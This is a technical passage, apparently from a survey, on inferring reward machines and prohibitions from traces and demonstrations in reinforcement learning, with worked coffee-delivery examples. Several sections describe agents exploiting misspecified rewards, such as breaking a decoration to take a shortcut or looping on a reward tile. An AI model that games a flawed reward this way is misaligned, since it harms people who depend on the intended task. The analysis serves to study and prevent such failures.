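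Across 120 test problems, local search found the best or equal-best solution on 85, constraint programming on 60, integer programming on 38, and tabu search, a local search variant that avoids recently visited machines, on 28. The exact solvers did well on small problems but usually fell behind on larger ones within the ten-minute limit. These figures measure how well each solver predicts the labels in the traces, not how sensibly it handles events the traces don't show in a given state.

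JIRP's SAT solver chooses rewards as well as states, which is why one candidate machine in the coffee example rewarded a second coffee. LRM chooses the transitions first, then averages the observed rewards, adding a small constant ε to the number of occurrences it divides by. If an event was never seen in a state, its reward there is therefore 0/ε, which is 0, although the machine can still send the agent to the wrong state after that event.

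The reward formula covers every possible label and gives a reward of 0 to those that appear in no trace, but the solvers choose next states only for labels in the traces. The definition of a reward machine requires a next state for every label, so an implementation has to add a rule for the rest. A self-loop, a reject state or an error message would all be compatible with the optimisation model.

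### Relearning when an unexpected label appears

LRM corrects some of these entries during training. The agent first collects traces with a random policy (for 200,000 steps in the experiments), and LRM infers a machine from them. From then on, LRM checks every new label against N(u, σ), the set of labels predicted for the current situation. If the new label isn't in the set, LRM adds the current trace to its data and searches for a better machine. It adopts the new machine only if that machine has a lower objective value than the current one, and the agent then relearns its policy from scratch.

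Every blank the agent reaches triggers this check, since a label the machine has never read in state u can't belong to any of the sets for u. ISA relearns only when an episode's outcome contradicts its automaton. An agent using ISA can therefore cross a rug many times without relearning, as long as the deliveries succeed, while one using LRM relearns at the first crossing, whether or not the reward matched its prediction.

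In Toro Icarte and colleagues' algorithm, LRM checks the label only after the machine has changed state and the agent has updated its policy. The provisional entry is therefore in use for at least one step, and if the event was a broken decoration, the check comes too late to prevent the damage.

LRM also comes close to using an unknown verdict. Its version of QRM updates the estimates for states other than the one the machine was in, but only if the new label belongs to the other state's expected set. Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced this rule to exclude experiences that would be impossible in the other state, such as finding a cookie in the green room when that state means the cookie is in the blue room. The rule also keeps guesses about blank entries out of those estimates.

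The full method worked well in three environments where the agent saw only its current room. Agents with learned machines reached an optimal policy on the cookie task and a near-optimal one on a symbol-matching task. Neural-network baselines, most of which had a learned memory, made little progress. QRM learned faster than a simpler algorithm that also used the machine's state, but it was less stable when tabu search supplied the machine. Toro Icarte and colleagues suggest that tabu search found worse machines and that this affected QRM more because it relies more on the machine's structure. That seems plausible, though the experiments didn't separate the effects of errors in blank entries from those of other errors.

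### What trace compression removes

In a gridworld, the agent often sees the same label many times in a row. LRM can delete these repeats before it searches for a machine, which reduces a million steps on the cookie task to about 49,000 labels. With less data to process, the solvers find better machines in the same time.

Compressed training traces never repeat a label consecutively, but the agent later runs the machine on uncompressed labels, which can repeat. Suppose a hallway label moves the machine from state 1 to state 2. No training trace shows a second hallway label in state 2, so the solver might make that label lead to state 3. An agent that took seven steps down the hallway would then change the machine's state just by walking.

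Toro Icarte and colleagues add a constraint to prevent this. If label σ leads from any state to state u, then σ must leave the machine in u when it occurs again:

δᵤ(u′, σ) = u implies δᵤ(u, σ) = u.

This convention fills in missing transitions by assuming that an immediate repeat of a label leaves the state unchanged. In the coffee example, it makes a second coffee a self-loop in Carrying, a transition that JIRP learned only from a counterexample. With three states, there are 27 ways to assign next states to a label, and ten of them satisfy this constraint.

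The constraint is wrong for tasks in which repeating an event reverses its effect. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe an environment where pressing a button turns off a force that pulls the agent down, and pressing it again turns the force back on. The correct machine switches between two states on the same label, so the constraint excludes it. They note that LRM may not find this machine even without compression, because the button changes how likely the next labels are but not which ones are possible.

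LRM also keeps the first label of a trace and starts deleting repeats from the second, because the machine makes its first move on the second label. If compression merged several hallway labels at the start, that move would wrongly be based on whatever label followed the hallway.

Prob-IRM compresses traces more aggressively than LRM. Parac and colleagues remove all the empty labels, then any repeats that this brings together. The trace {coffee}, {}, {coffee}, {}, {office} becomes coffee, office, as does a trace with only one visit to the coffee machine. If the task is to fetch two coffees before going to the office, a goal trace and an incomplete trace can end up identical, and no machine can accept one without accepting the other. LRM's compression would keep the empty label between the visits, so a machine could still count them.

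Removing empty labels from the training data also limits how the learned machine can handle unseen labels. If the learner sent every unseen label to a reject state, the agent would fail at the first empty cell. A guard such as "not office" would cause a similar problem by firing on almost every step. The default self-loop is safe here as long as each guard requires some event to be true.

Compression can also weaken counterexamples. The trace coffee, coffee, office shows that a second coffee doesn't cancel the first, but after compression it only shows that coffee followed by office succeeds. If a machine fails on the full trace but fits the compressed one, adding the compressed trace to the data won't correct the error.

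### Short guards fill entries too

A guard can fill many entries at once. With eight events, a guard that mentions k of them holds for 2⁸⁻ᵏ labels. "Coffee and not decoration" holds for 64 labels and "coffee" for 128. The additional 64 labels contain both coffee and a decoration. If the two never occur together in the traces, both guards fit, and a learner that prefers short formulas will choose "coffee" unless another constraint prevents it.

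The completion convention doesn't apply to these entries because they are no longer blank. Even a machine that rejects every label without a matching guard would accept coffee and a decoration in the same cell. To be cautious about new combinations, a learner has to limit both its guards and its default.

Furelos-Blanco and colleagues' example coffee automaton has this weakness, but the machine that Parac and colleagues show for the same task does not.

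| Transition | Furelos-Blanco and colleagues | Parac and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Start to Carrying | coffee, not office | coffee, not office, not decoration |
| Start to accepting | coffee, office | coffee, office, not decoration |
| Start to rejecting | decoration, not coffee | decoration |
| Carrying to accepting | office | office, not decoration |
| Carrying to rejecting | decoration, not office | decoration |

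With the guards on the left, an agent that enters a cell with both coffee and a decoration moves to Carrying. If it then enters an office cell that also contains a decoration, it succeeds. The guards on the right reject the agent in both cases.

The shorter version results from how ISA keeps its automata deterministic. If two guards lead from one state to different states, some event must be true in one and false in the other, so that both can't hold at once. In Start, adding "not coffee" to the rejecting guard separates it from both success guards. The safer solution adds "not decoration" to each success guard instead, which takes one more condition. The left-hand automaton has nine conditions and the right-hand one has ten. In Carrying, the two solutions are equally long, so length doesn't favour either.

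The difference never matters in the ISA experiments, because decorations always have a cell to themselves. It would matter in an office where a vase and the coffee machine shared a cell. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues consider negated events a less important part of a subgoal, since these usually come from the requirement of determinism. When they reuse an old policy for a new guard, they compare only the events that must be true, which worked better than comparing the negations too. That makes sense for finding the next place to go, but the negations also determine which guard is satisfied when two events occur together.

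Prob-IRM's scoring also favors shorter guards because it penalizes a machine for the length of its rules. In the simplest length measure that Parac and colleagues describe, the rule that adds "not decoration" to a guard has length 3. Omitting that rule improves the score if the examples that require it have a combined penalty below 3. The designer can change the weights, but examples of a rare combination need enough total weight to justify the longer guard.

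LRM avoids this kind of generalisation because each label has its own entry. A transition for {coffee} does not apply to {coffee, mail}, even when that combination is unseen, but this leaves more blank entries for the solver to fill.

### Which convention suits which task

The coffee task favors a default self-loop. If each cell has at most one event, there are nine possible labels, so Start and Carrying have 18 entries between them. One clean delivery that passes through some empty cells fills four. In the intended machine, 12 of the remaining 14 entries are self-loops, for events such as entering the office too early or passing the mail. The other two, for decorations, lead to the reject state. A default self-loop therefore gets 12 of the 14 missing entries right, while a default reject state gets two.

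Those two mistakes may still be worse than the 12, since they let the agent earn a reward for a delivery that should have failed. Let p be the probability that the rug is forbidden. On the intended machine, an agent that crosses the rug earns 0.478(1 − p) on average, and one that takes the detour earns 0.314. The self-loop is therefore better if p is below about 0.34. If crossing a forbidden rug also does damage worth 1, the threshold falls to about 0.11.

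An unknown verdict is the best choice when somebody can easily resolve it. If p is 0.2 and crossing a forbidden rug only wastes the trip, the expected value is 0.383 for the self-loop, 0.314 for the detour, and 0.445 for an agent that knows the answer before it chooses a route. Asking can therefore add up to about 0.063 in the first episode, and the answer remains useful in every later one. Relearning on contact can provide the same information without a teacher, but it risks one bad crossing.

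A designer who knows something about the events can also set a different default for each one. In the coffee task, a reject state for decorations and a self-loop for everything else would fill all 14 blanks correctly. This takes far less knowledge than writing the whole machine, but the designer has to know that decorations cause failure.

The experiments with LRM and ISA don't test these choices directly. Toro Icarte and colleagues varied the solver and the reinforcement learning algorithm, and Furelos-Blanco and colleagues compared learned automata with handwritten ones that used the same default self-loop. Their results show that agents can perform well with these conventions in the environments tested. Measuring how much the convention contributes would require giving one learner the same traces under several defaults, then testing the agents where the missing events occur.

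## Why demonstrations of success leave out prohibitions

In the coffee task, a default self-loop filled every blank entry correctly except the two for decorations. More successful demonstrations would not have fixed those two entries, because a demonstrator who delivers coffee properly never steps on a decoration.

The intended machine and the decoration-blind machine give the same rewards for every sequence without a decoration, so both fit every successful demonstration. Checking fit alone can't distinguish them, and a preference for small machines favors the decoration-blind one. The intended machine has a reject state, which no successful trace requires, and ISA leaves that state out until it has a dead-end trace. In a machine that outputs rewards step by step, Broken and Delivered can share a state, since both give 0 reward from then on. The prohibition then adds a transition instead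 of a state, but no successful trace forces the learner to include that transition.

Searching for the most specific automaton can instead produce one that prohibits too much. Given enough states, the automaton prohibits decorations because no successful demonstration includes one, but it also prohibits mail if no demonstrator happened to pass the mail.

### The decoration shortcut

Suppose an agent with coffee can take two routes to the office. The shortcut crosses a decoration and takes four steps before the rewarded step, while the detour avoids the decoration and takes eight. With γ = 0.9, the shortcut is worth 0.9⁴ on the learned machine and the detour is worth 0.9⁸.

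| Route | Learned machine | Intended machine |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut across the decoration | 0.656 | 0 |
| Detour | 0.430 | 0.430 |

The agent takes the shortcut and earns nothing on the intended machine. Further demonstrations of the detour don't change this, because the detour earns 0.430 on both the learned and the intended machine. Saving even one step makes a route about 1.11 times as valuable, so an optimal agent will break a decoration to do it.

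Successful demonstrations can still contain a clue about prohibitions, because a demonstrator who knew about a shortcut but took the longer route presumably had a reason. Researchers disagree about whether a learner can recover prohibitions from such evidence alone.

### What an avoided shortcut is worth as evidence

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the clue into a calculation. The learner already knows the environment and the reward, and it has to work out which states, actions or features are forbidden. It assumes that a demonstrator chooses a route ξ with probability

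P(ξ) = e^(βR(ξ)) / Z,

where R(ξ) is the route's return and Z is the sum of e^(βR) over all permitted routes. The number β describes how reliably the demonstrator picks better routes. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at very high values the demonstrator almost always takes the best route.

A ban C removes some routes, which reduces the sum to Z(C). The probability of N demonstrations is the product of their e^(βR) terms divided by Z(C)^N, or 0 if any demonstration breaks the ban. The numerator doesn't depend on C, so the most likely ban is the one that makes Z(C) smallest without ruling out a demonstration. The learner therefore looks for the ban that removes routes with the greatest total probability but none that a demonstrator took.

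If the shortcut and the detour are the only routes, a ban on the decoration means the demonstrator takes the detour with probability 1. The table shows how strongly the demonstrations favour the ban for three values of β.

| β | Probability of the detour without a ban | Odds for the ban after one detour | After five detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2 to 1 | 32 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 2.3 to 1 | 58 to 1 |
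| 10 | 0.09 | 10.5 to 1 | about 130,000 to 1 |

These odds assume that the ban and its absence were equally likely beforehand, as Scobee and Sastry do.

If the learner may combine bans freely, it maximizes the likelihood by forbidding everything that nobody demonstrated. To avoid this, Scobee and Sastry add one ban at a time, always choosing the one that removes the most remaining probability. They stop when the next ban would reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the demonstrated and predicted routes by less than a threshold. Each ban reduces this divergence by the logarithm of the ratio of Z before the ban to Z after it.

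Suppose the office also has a 20-step route that crosses a second decoration in a far corner. With β = 10, banning the first decoration's cell removes 90.1% of the probability and improves the fit by 2.32. Banning the second cell would then improve it by only 0.04. Scobee and Sastry use a threshold of 0.1 in their main experiments, so the learner would stop after the first ban and leave the second decoration unprotected. If the learner has a "decoration" feature, it can ban both cells at once. It chooses this ban because it removes 90.6% of the probability, slightly more than banning the first cell alone.

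Scobee and Sastry tested the method on a 9 by 9 grid with 100 simulated demonstrations. It recovered a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states, but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right of the start, so the demonstrators would rarely have made that move even without the ban. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the learner matched the demonstrated routes closely but also inferred many bans that did not exist.

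In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The learner first estimated a reward from people who crossed the same space when it was empty. It then inferred an obstacle in the middle, though it marked only some of the obstacle's cells and wrongly marked three cells elsewhere.

The formula is exact only when the outcome of each action is certain. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extend it to random outcomes and also estimate how much risk the demonstrator tolerates. They report that this does not increase the computational complexity.

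### Cheaper routes as examples of failure

A stricter version of the argument does not use probabilities. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) assume that each demonstration is the most efficient safe way to do its task. Any more efficient route that satisfies the known rules must then break an unknown one. The learner searches for such routes and treats them as failures, although nobody has taken them.

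One inferred failure often doesn't show which cells are forbidden. Suppose the shortcut crosses three cells that the demonstrator did not enter. At least one of them must be forbidden, which leaves seven possible combinations. If a demonstration of another errand passes through two of the three, the third must be forbidden. Chou and colleagues also reduce the ambiguity by varying only a small part of a demonstrated route, so that few cells could explain the failure.

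The learner then solves an integer program that assigns each cell a 0 for safe or a 1 for forbidden. Every cell on a demonstrated route must be 0, and every more efficient route must contain at least one 1. The learner concludes that a cell is certainly forbidden if setting it to 0 leaves no solution.

Chou and colleagues illustrate the gain on a 5 by 5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region. Before any demonstrations, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible sets of forbidden cells.

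| Demonstrations | Sets that fit the demonstrations | Sets that also fit the inferred failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The inferred failures removed almost all of the uncertainty, but no further demonstration could show which of the last three sets was correct. Two cells remained in doubt, and no shorter route on this grid crosses just one of them.

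Chou and colleagues prove a more general limit. If an agent moves at most Δx per step, the learner can be certain that a point is forbidden only if it lies within Δx of the forbidden region's edge. A route that goes deeper also passes through this outer layer, so the layer alone might explain why the route is forbidden. The cost function also affects what the learner can infer. When cost means distance, a demonstrator who walks in a straight line reveals nothing about what is forbidden, because no shorter route exists.

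The method can allow for a demonstrator who is not quite optimal. If a demonstration may be up to 1 + δ times as long as the shortest successful route, the learner counts a route as a failure only if it is shorter than the demonstration's length divided by 1 + δ. In the office, the detour takes nine steps and the shortcut five. With δ = 0.25, the cut-off is 7.2 steps, so the shortcut still counts as a failure. With δ = 0.8, the cut-off falls to five steps. The shortcut is no longer below it, so the learner can't infer anything about the shortcut from the demonstration.

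In one of Chou and colleagues' experiments, people drove a simulated car. The researchers treated routes with a cost below 90% of the human's as certainly unsafe. For routes between 90% and 100%, the assigned probability of being unsafe fell from 1 to 0 as the cost rose. The learner's error was higher than in any of the other experiments, as they expected because the demonstrators were imperfect.

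### Bans in larger environments

Both methods examine individual states or cells, which becomes impractical in large or continuous environments. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2020) train a neural network to estimate whether each combination of state and action is permitted. An agent learns to maximise the known reward under the current estimates. Training then raises the network's estimates for what the expert does and lowers them for what only the agent does, and the process repeats. An extra term in the objective discourages unnecessary bans.

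One experiment closely resembles the exploitation of a faulty reward machine. An agent is supposed to drive clockwise around a track and receives a reward of 3 each time it enters a marked tile. An ordinary agent steps back and forth on one tile and earns more than the expert, who completes the laps. With the learned prohibitions, agents match the expert's performance under the same reward.

The method also worked on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, which could move backwards more easily than forwards but were not allowed to go far backwards. A baseline adapted from imitation learning did equally well in these tests. But when Anwar and colleagues transferred the bans learned from Ant to a point-shaped robot and to an Ant with two disabled legs, only agents with the new method's bans reached expert performance. The baselines' bans prevented every violation, but agents with those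 bans earned less reward than agents that ignored the rules. The baselines had apparently forbidden too much, which was harder to notice while the agent did the same task as the expert.

More recent work still has to make the same compromise. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) propose SafeQIL, whose value estimates combine expected reward with an assessment of safety. The method is meant to keep the agent close to the demonstrations without making it reject every high-reward route that might contain an unsafe step.

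### Where the inference fails

Avoided shortcuts are unreliable evidence of a prohibition because the demonstrator may have another reason to take the longer route, such as enjoying the view from a window. If the learner uses β = 10, five such walks support a ban on the shortcut by about 130,000 to 1, even if no ban exists. Repetition makes the error worse because the learner treats each instance of the same habit as independent evidence.

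Mistakes in the demonstrations cause the opposite error, in which the learner misses a real ban. In Scobee and Sastry's formula, a ban has probability 0 if even one demonstration breaks it. If 99 demonstrators avoid a decoration and the hundredth clips it, the learner cannot infer the ban on touching it. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this limitation and leave occasional violations to future work.

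Another objection is that some hazards, such as the decoration in the far corner, are not on any shortcut. Leaving out the ban on such a hazard does no harm until someone moves the coffee machine or gives the agent a different errand. Demonstrations of several tasks help, and Chou and colleagues designed their method to combine them.

The most serious difficulty for task automata is an unlabelled event. If the labelling function has no "decoration" event, the decorated cell produces the same empty label as an ordinary cell. Both routes then produce a few empty labels followed by "office". A machine that reads only these labels could distinguish the routes by counting steps, but it could not express a rule about decorations. Scobee and Sastry's learner could still ban the cell itself, but the ban would not protect the decoration if it were moved to another cell.

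These methods also assume that the learner knows the reward, which a learner of task automata must still infer. Suppose the detour passes the mail. "Collect the mail on the way" and "avoid decorations" both rule out the shortcut and allow the detour, so they explain the demonstrations equally well. If the learner picks the first, the agent will fetch the mail in every new office and still walk over decorations. A demonstration from a starting point where the mail is out of the way would distinguish the two explanations.

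### Inferring the task and the ban together

*Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues, 2021) addresses the case where the task is unknown. Its method, DISS, measures the surprise of a demonstration ξ as −ln P(ξ), where P(ξ) is the probability of the demonstration if the demonstrator were pursuing the candidate task. DISS searches for an automaton for which the sum of the automaton's size and the demonstration's surprise is low. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues later combined DISS with answers from a language model.

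DISS alternates between two steps. It looks for a route whose label, if switched between success and failure, would make the demonstrations less surprising. It then uses an ordinary automaton learner to find a small automaton that fits all the labels conjectured so far. In the office, the most useful conjecture would be to label the shortcut a failure.

A learner that prefers small machines can still include prohibitions if its score also counts how surprising it is that the demonstrator passed up a better route. With two routes and β = 10, each detour adds 2.36 to the surprise under the machine without the prohibition and nothing under the machine with it. If the reject state and its transitions add 8 to the machine's size, the larger machine has the better score from the fourth demonstration onwards.

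The paper's main example is the grid with water, drying and recharging tiles. DISS can infer the drying rule, which prohibits recharging while wet, from a demonstration that includes no failure. But the example treats the ban on lava as prior knowledge, so it doesn't show that the learner could discover every prohibition by itself.

DISS also tolerates imperfect demonstrations better. *Learning Deterministic Finite Automata Decompositions from Examples and Demonstrations*, which reran the grid task in 2022 with a different automaton learner, treats a demonstration as an unlabelled path biased towards success. An occasional failure therefore doesn't rule out the true task, though the learner still needs a realistic model of how the demonstrator chooses actions.

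### Reward machines built from demonstrations

Methods that build reward machines directly from demonstrations generally do not infer why the demonstrator avoided something. *Disentangled Planning and Control in Vision Based Robotics via Reward Machines* (Camacho, Varley and colleagues, 2020) describes each moment of a demonstration by a set of true-or-false features, such as whether the gripper holds the red block. Each combination of feature values becomes a machine state, and the learner connects states that follow one another in a demonstration. The machine gives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal state, whatever the route.

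Such a machine can still enforce a prohibition if the forbidden event leaves a lasting trace in the features. Suppose one feature records whether a vase is intact. The machine state with the blocks in place and the vase broken then differs from the demonstrated goal, and the designer can exclude it from the goal states. If the features describe only the gripper and the blocks, the robot can break the vase and still collect the full reward.

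Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024), in *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, go further by also learning the features from video. A neural network converts each frame into a vector, and a clustering algorithm groups similar frames. The method relies on demonstrations spending more time at subgoals than elsewhere. Each cluster becomes a subgoal with one typical image, and the machine changes state when the camera's view is close enough to that image. The learner includes only transitions that occur in the demonstrations.

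Baert and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks in which a robot arm stacked or placed two or three blocks. One demonstration was enough for each stacking task, because the blocks had to go in a fixed order. Placing three blocks took six demonstrations, one for each possible order. The method found the correct machine for all five tasks. Over ten training runs per task, agents using the learned machines generally placed the blocks about as accurately as agents using a handwritten machine that relied on the blocks' true positions.

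None of the tasks included a prohibition, so the experiments don't show whether the method could recover one. Its design suggests that it could not, because an event that never occurs in a demonstration has no frames, and so forms no cluster and gets no label. If the robot knocked over a vase and the view matched none of the typical images, the machine would stay in its current state.

The reward that Baert and colleagues use for training would hardly discourage a robot from knocking over the vase. They give each machine state a potential of γᵈ, where d is the number of transitions left to the goal, and a step that makes no progress receives a penalty of (1 − γ)γᵈ. With γ = 0.9 and one transition to go, the penalty is 0.09. Knocking over the vase would receive the same penalty as any other wasted step, so a robot that saved two steps by doing so would earn more reward overall.

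### Labelled failures and written rules

A single labelled failure can rule out an automaton that lacks a prohibition, which no number of successes can do. For example, the trace "coffee, decoration, office" with no reward for the delivery rules out the machine that ignores decorations. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues give a similar example from their grid, where labelling one route from the water straight to the recharging tile as a failure rules out the automaton without the drying rule.

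One failure does not fully determine the prohibition, however. The automaton for the coffee task has two unfinished states, Start and Carrying, and a decoration needs a transition to the reject state from each. A failure after breaking a decoration with coffee in hand does not establish what happens if the agent breaks one on the way to the coffee machine. The learner could also fit the failure by sending the automaton from Carrying back to Start, which would let the agent break a decoration, fetch another coffee and still earn the reward. The traces "decoration, coffee, office" and "coffee, decoration, coffee, office", both without reward, would exclude these errors. As with a membership query, the designer can supply them without any decoration being broken.

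An expert's policy can supply similar information if the learner can ask what the expert would do after a breakage. Shehab and colleagues model an expert who prefers higher reward but otherwise acts as randomly as possible. After breaking a decoration, this expert can get no more reward and would move at random, whereas an expert with coffee who has broken nothing would head for the office. The method uses this kind of difference between actions in the same cell. Ordinary demonstrations seldom show what happens after a breakage, and never do if the designer keeps only the successes.

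The designer can also state the prohibition separately and leave the rest of the task to the learner. "Never touch a decoration" needs an automaton with two states, Intact and Broken. The training program runs it alongside the learned machine and passes on the learned machine's reward only while the two-state automaton is in Intact. The shortcut is then worth 0 and the detour 0.430, even though the learned machine still ignores decorations.

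This reverses the division of work in constraint inference. Anwar and colleagues argue that the designer can often write the main reward easily, while the prohibitions are hard to specify. For the coffee task, the reverse seems just as plausible, because the rule about decorations is short and the order of the stages takes more effort to write down. Written rules still need a detector for each prohibited event, and they cover only the hazards that the designer remembers. Scobee and Sastry suggest a compromise in which the designer lists plausible constraints and the demonstrations determine which ones apply. The designer still has to recognise the possible hazards.

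### Asking for the missing demonstration

If the demonstrations don't show whether something is prohibited, the learner can request one that would. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a robot that learns to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table. Its teacher keeps the cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the teacher doesn't care about the laptop or was concentrating on the cup.

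Merker and colleagues' method, ASQ, uses the variation between demonstrations to decide what to ask. A feature should vary less when the teacher controls it carefully than when the teacher neglects it. To judge what counts as a lot of variation, they simulate robots that optimise each feature and robots that ignore it. The learner then finds the set of neglected features that best explains the observed variation. It names these features to the teacher, for instance with "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and requests more demonstrations. When it estimates the reward, it weights the new demonstrations more heavily for the features it named and less heavily for the others.

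In simulation, the learner started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then received up to five more. ASQ generally recovered the reward faster than methods that asked about random features. When Merker and colleagues added four irrelevant objects, a language model first removed features unlikely to matter, and ASQ kept its advantage.

They also ran a study in which 12 people taught a real robot arm. Each person gave demonstrations under three conditions: without guidance, after watching the robot act on what it had learned, and after hearing which feature it was uncertain about. The average change in reward, on a normalised scale, was −0.018 without guidance, −0.016 after watching the robot and +0.021 after the explanation. The differences were statistically significant but small. Part of the benefit may come from the weighting, which the main comparison applied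 only to demonstrations that followed an explanation. The robot also always named the right feature, so the study tested whether people can use an accurate explanation, not whether the robot can produce one.

For a prohibition, finding the gap may be the harder part. If the only feature is whether the robot touched a decoration, its value is 0 in every success. ASQ could misclassify this lack of variation as careful avoidance, even if the teacher never came near a decoration. Distance to the nearest decoration would be a better feature because it varies between routes. The robot can ask about either feature only if it is on the robot's list of candidates.

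In the office, the learner could ask the demonstrator to make a delivery from a starting point where the shortest route crosses a decoration. A detour would be evidence that crossing decorations is prohibited. If the demonstrator walks straight across and the delivery still counts as a success, decorations are probably harmless there. Either result would give the learner more information than another delivery along a route with no decoration in the way.

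## How a learned machine withholds reward from valid ways of doing the task

Successful demonstrations can leave out valid alternatives as well as prohibitions. Suppose the task is to collect coffee and mail in either order and then go to the office. If the demonstrator always fetches the coffee first, the learner may infer a machine that rewards only that order and is therefore under-generalised.

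### How the error gets into the machine

Suppose the only successes in the record follow the sequence "coffee, mail, office", and the record also has some unrewarded office visits with only one of the two items or with neither. The intended machine has four states in which the task is unfinished: Nothing, Coffee, Mail and Both. But Nothing, Coffee and Both are enough to fit the record. Coffee leads from Nothing to Coffee, mail leads from Coffee to Both, and visiting the office in Both earns the reward. A learning algorithm that favors small machines will choose this chain, or another machine of the same size, over the intended one.

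The traces require only that mail alone doesn't earn a reward at the office. With a default self-loop, the chain ignores mail collected too early. If all unfamiliar events lead to a reject state instead, early mail ends the task in failure. The self-loop could only make the machine give too much reward in the rug example, but here it makes the machine give too little, because the event it ignores is progress.

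A learner that searches for the most specific machine is designed to reject new orderings. If it has more states than the task needs, it will also memorise coincidences in the sample, such as a visit to A that every demonstrator happened to make. A single detection error can cause a similar problem when the machine must fit every trace. Suppose that in the plain coffee task an agent with coffee breaks a decoration, but the event detector reports mail. The trace "coffee, mail" then ends in failure, so the learner has to make mail a cause of failure. Parac and colleagues use finite penalties, so their learner could leave the misread trace unexplained.

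People also make this mistake. In *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*, Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024) warn that designers who write detailed specifications may unintentionally prescribe an order. Testing a reward against demonstrations can reinforce the error. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks* (2026) describes a method in which a language model writes rewards and a program checks them against an expert policy's behaviour. In one case involving a key, every expert demonstration would fail a check, and the program would prompt the model to try again. But an agent can also hold the key until it reaches the goal, which the expert never did.

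### How many orderings a chain leaves out

With k subgoals that the agent can complete in any order, there are k! orderings. A machine that rewards all of them needs 2ᵏ progress states, one for each set of completed subgoals, as Levina, Pappas and colleagues (2025) note in *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks*. It needs this many because any two histories with different sets of completed subgoals require different states. Suppose the first history includes the coffee and the second doesn't. If the agent now collects everything still missing from the first history and goes to the office, it should get the reward after the first history but not after the second.

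A chain that a learner infers from one ordering has only k + 1 progress states, because it records how far the agent has got along that ordering.

| Order-free subgoals | Valid orderings | Progress states in the chain | Progress states needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 24 | 5 | 16 |
| 5 | 120 | 6 | 32 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 9 | 256 |

Robots that learn from a few demonstrations face the same problem. In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) present FLORA, which learns a measure of progress from as few as five demonstrations and rewards the robot for increasing it. They give the example of assembling a table with four legs. If every demonstration attaches the legs in the same order, the learned measure discourages the other 23 orders. They list this as a limitation and leave it to future work.

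Researchers used a simulated lever-pulling task to measure what happens when demonstrations cover too few positions. They scored how well the learned reward ranked good and bad attempts. With demonstrations from an eighth of the range, the score on the original task was 0.89, the same as the reference. At new positions, it was 0.17, compared with 0.92 for demonstrations from the whole range. A designer who tested only the original task would have missed the problem.

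FLORA adds its progress reward to the environment's own reward for finishing, in a form designed to leave the best policy unchanged. A mistaken measure of progress should therefore slow the robot's learning without changing which behaviour is best. When a learned machine supplies all the reward, its errors can change which behaviour is best.

### Coffee and mail on a line

The coffee-and-mail task can be set on a line of cells, with the agent starting at 0, the mail at 2, the coffee at 5 and the office at 8. The agent moves one cell per step and picks up each item as it passes. At the office, it spends one more step handing everything over, which produces the office label and earns the reward. With γ = 0.9, a delivery after n moves is therefore worth 0.9ⁿ.

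| Machine | Shortest rewarded route | Moves | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0, 2, 5, 8 | 8 | 0.430 |
| Chain that ignores early mail | 0, 5, 2, 8 | 14 | 0.229 |
| Chain that rejects early mail | none | none | 0 |

If the chain ignores early mail, the agent gets no credit for collecting the mail on its second move. It has to fetch the coffee, walk back three cells to the mail, and then walk six cells to the office. If the chain rejects early mail, the agent can't succeed at all, because it has to cross the mail's cell to reach the coffee.

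Neither error would show on a line with the coffee at 2 and the mail at 5, because the direct route there produces "coffee, mail, office", and all three machines give it a value of 0.430. A learner whose traces came from that line could fit them perfectly and still produce a machine that fails when the two items swap places.

These values are for the case where the learned machine supplies the reward. If the environment supplies it and the agent uses the machine only as a memory, the agent can still learn the eight-move route, because it can infer from its position that it must already have passed the mail.

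### Whether withholding reward is the safer error

Withholding reward has one advantage that we can prove. Suppose that both machines give rewards of 0 or 1, and that the learned machine never pays where the intended one doesn't. At every step, the learned reward is then no higher than the intended reward, so

Ĵ(π) ≤ J(π)

for every policy π. The agent's return on the learned machine can't overstate what its behaviour is worth. An agent that earns 0.229 under the chain really does deliver both items. Over-generalised machines offer no such assurance, as the decoration-blind machine showed when it gave 0.478 for a delivery worth nothing.

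However, the inequality doesn't limit how much return the agent can lose. Under the chain that ignores early mail, the agent loses 0.201, or 47% of what it could have earned. For the chain that rejects early mail, the inequality guarantees only that the return is at least 0.

On this line, an over-generalised machine that leaves out the mail and rewards coffee followed by the office would do better. The agent takes the direct route, collects the mail on the way, and earns 0.430 on the intended machine. If the mail is at −3 instead, the comparison reverses. The agent now delivers the coffee without the mail and earns nothing, while either chain leads to a valid delivery after 24 moves, worth 0.080. The best possible delivery takes 14 moves and is worth 0.229. Which error does more harm therefore depends on the layout as well as the machine.

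When a task becomes impossible, the agent can also lose its reason to be careful. In the coffee task, the only penalty for breaking a decoration is losing the delivery reward. If the machine can never give that reward, the agent loses nothing by breaking a decoration. Some designers also penalize the agent for every step. If the penalty is 1 per step and early mail ends the episode, the agent on the line will learn to walk straight to the mail, because it loses less reward by failing after two moves than by wandering until time runs out.

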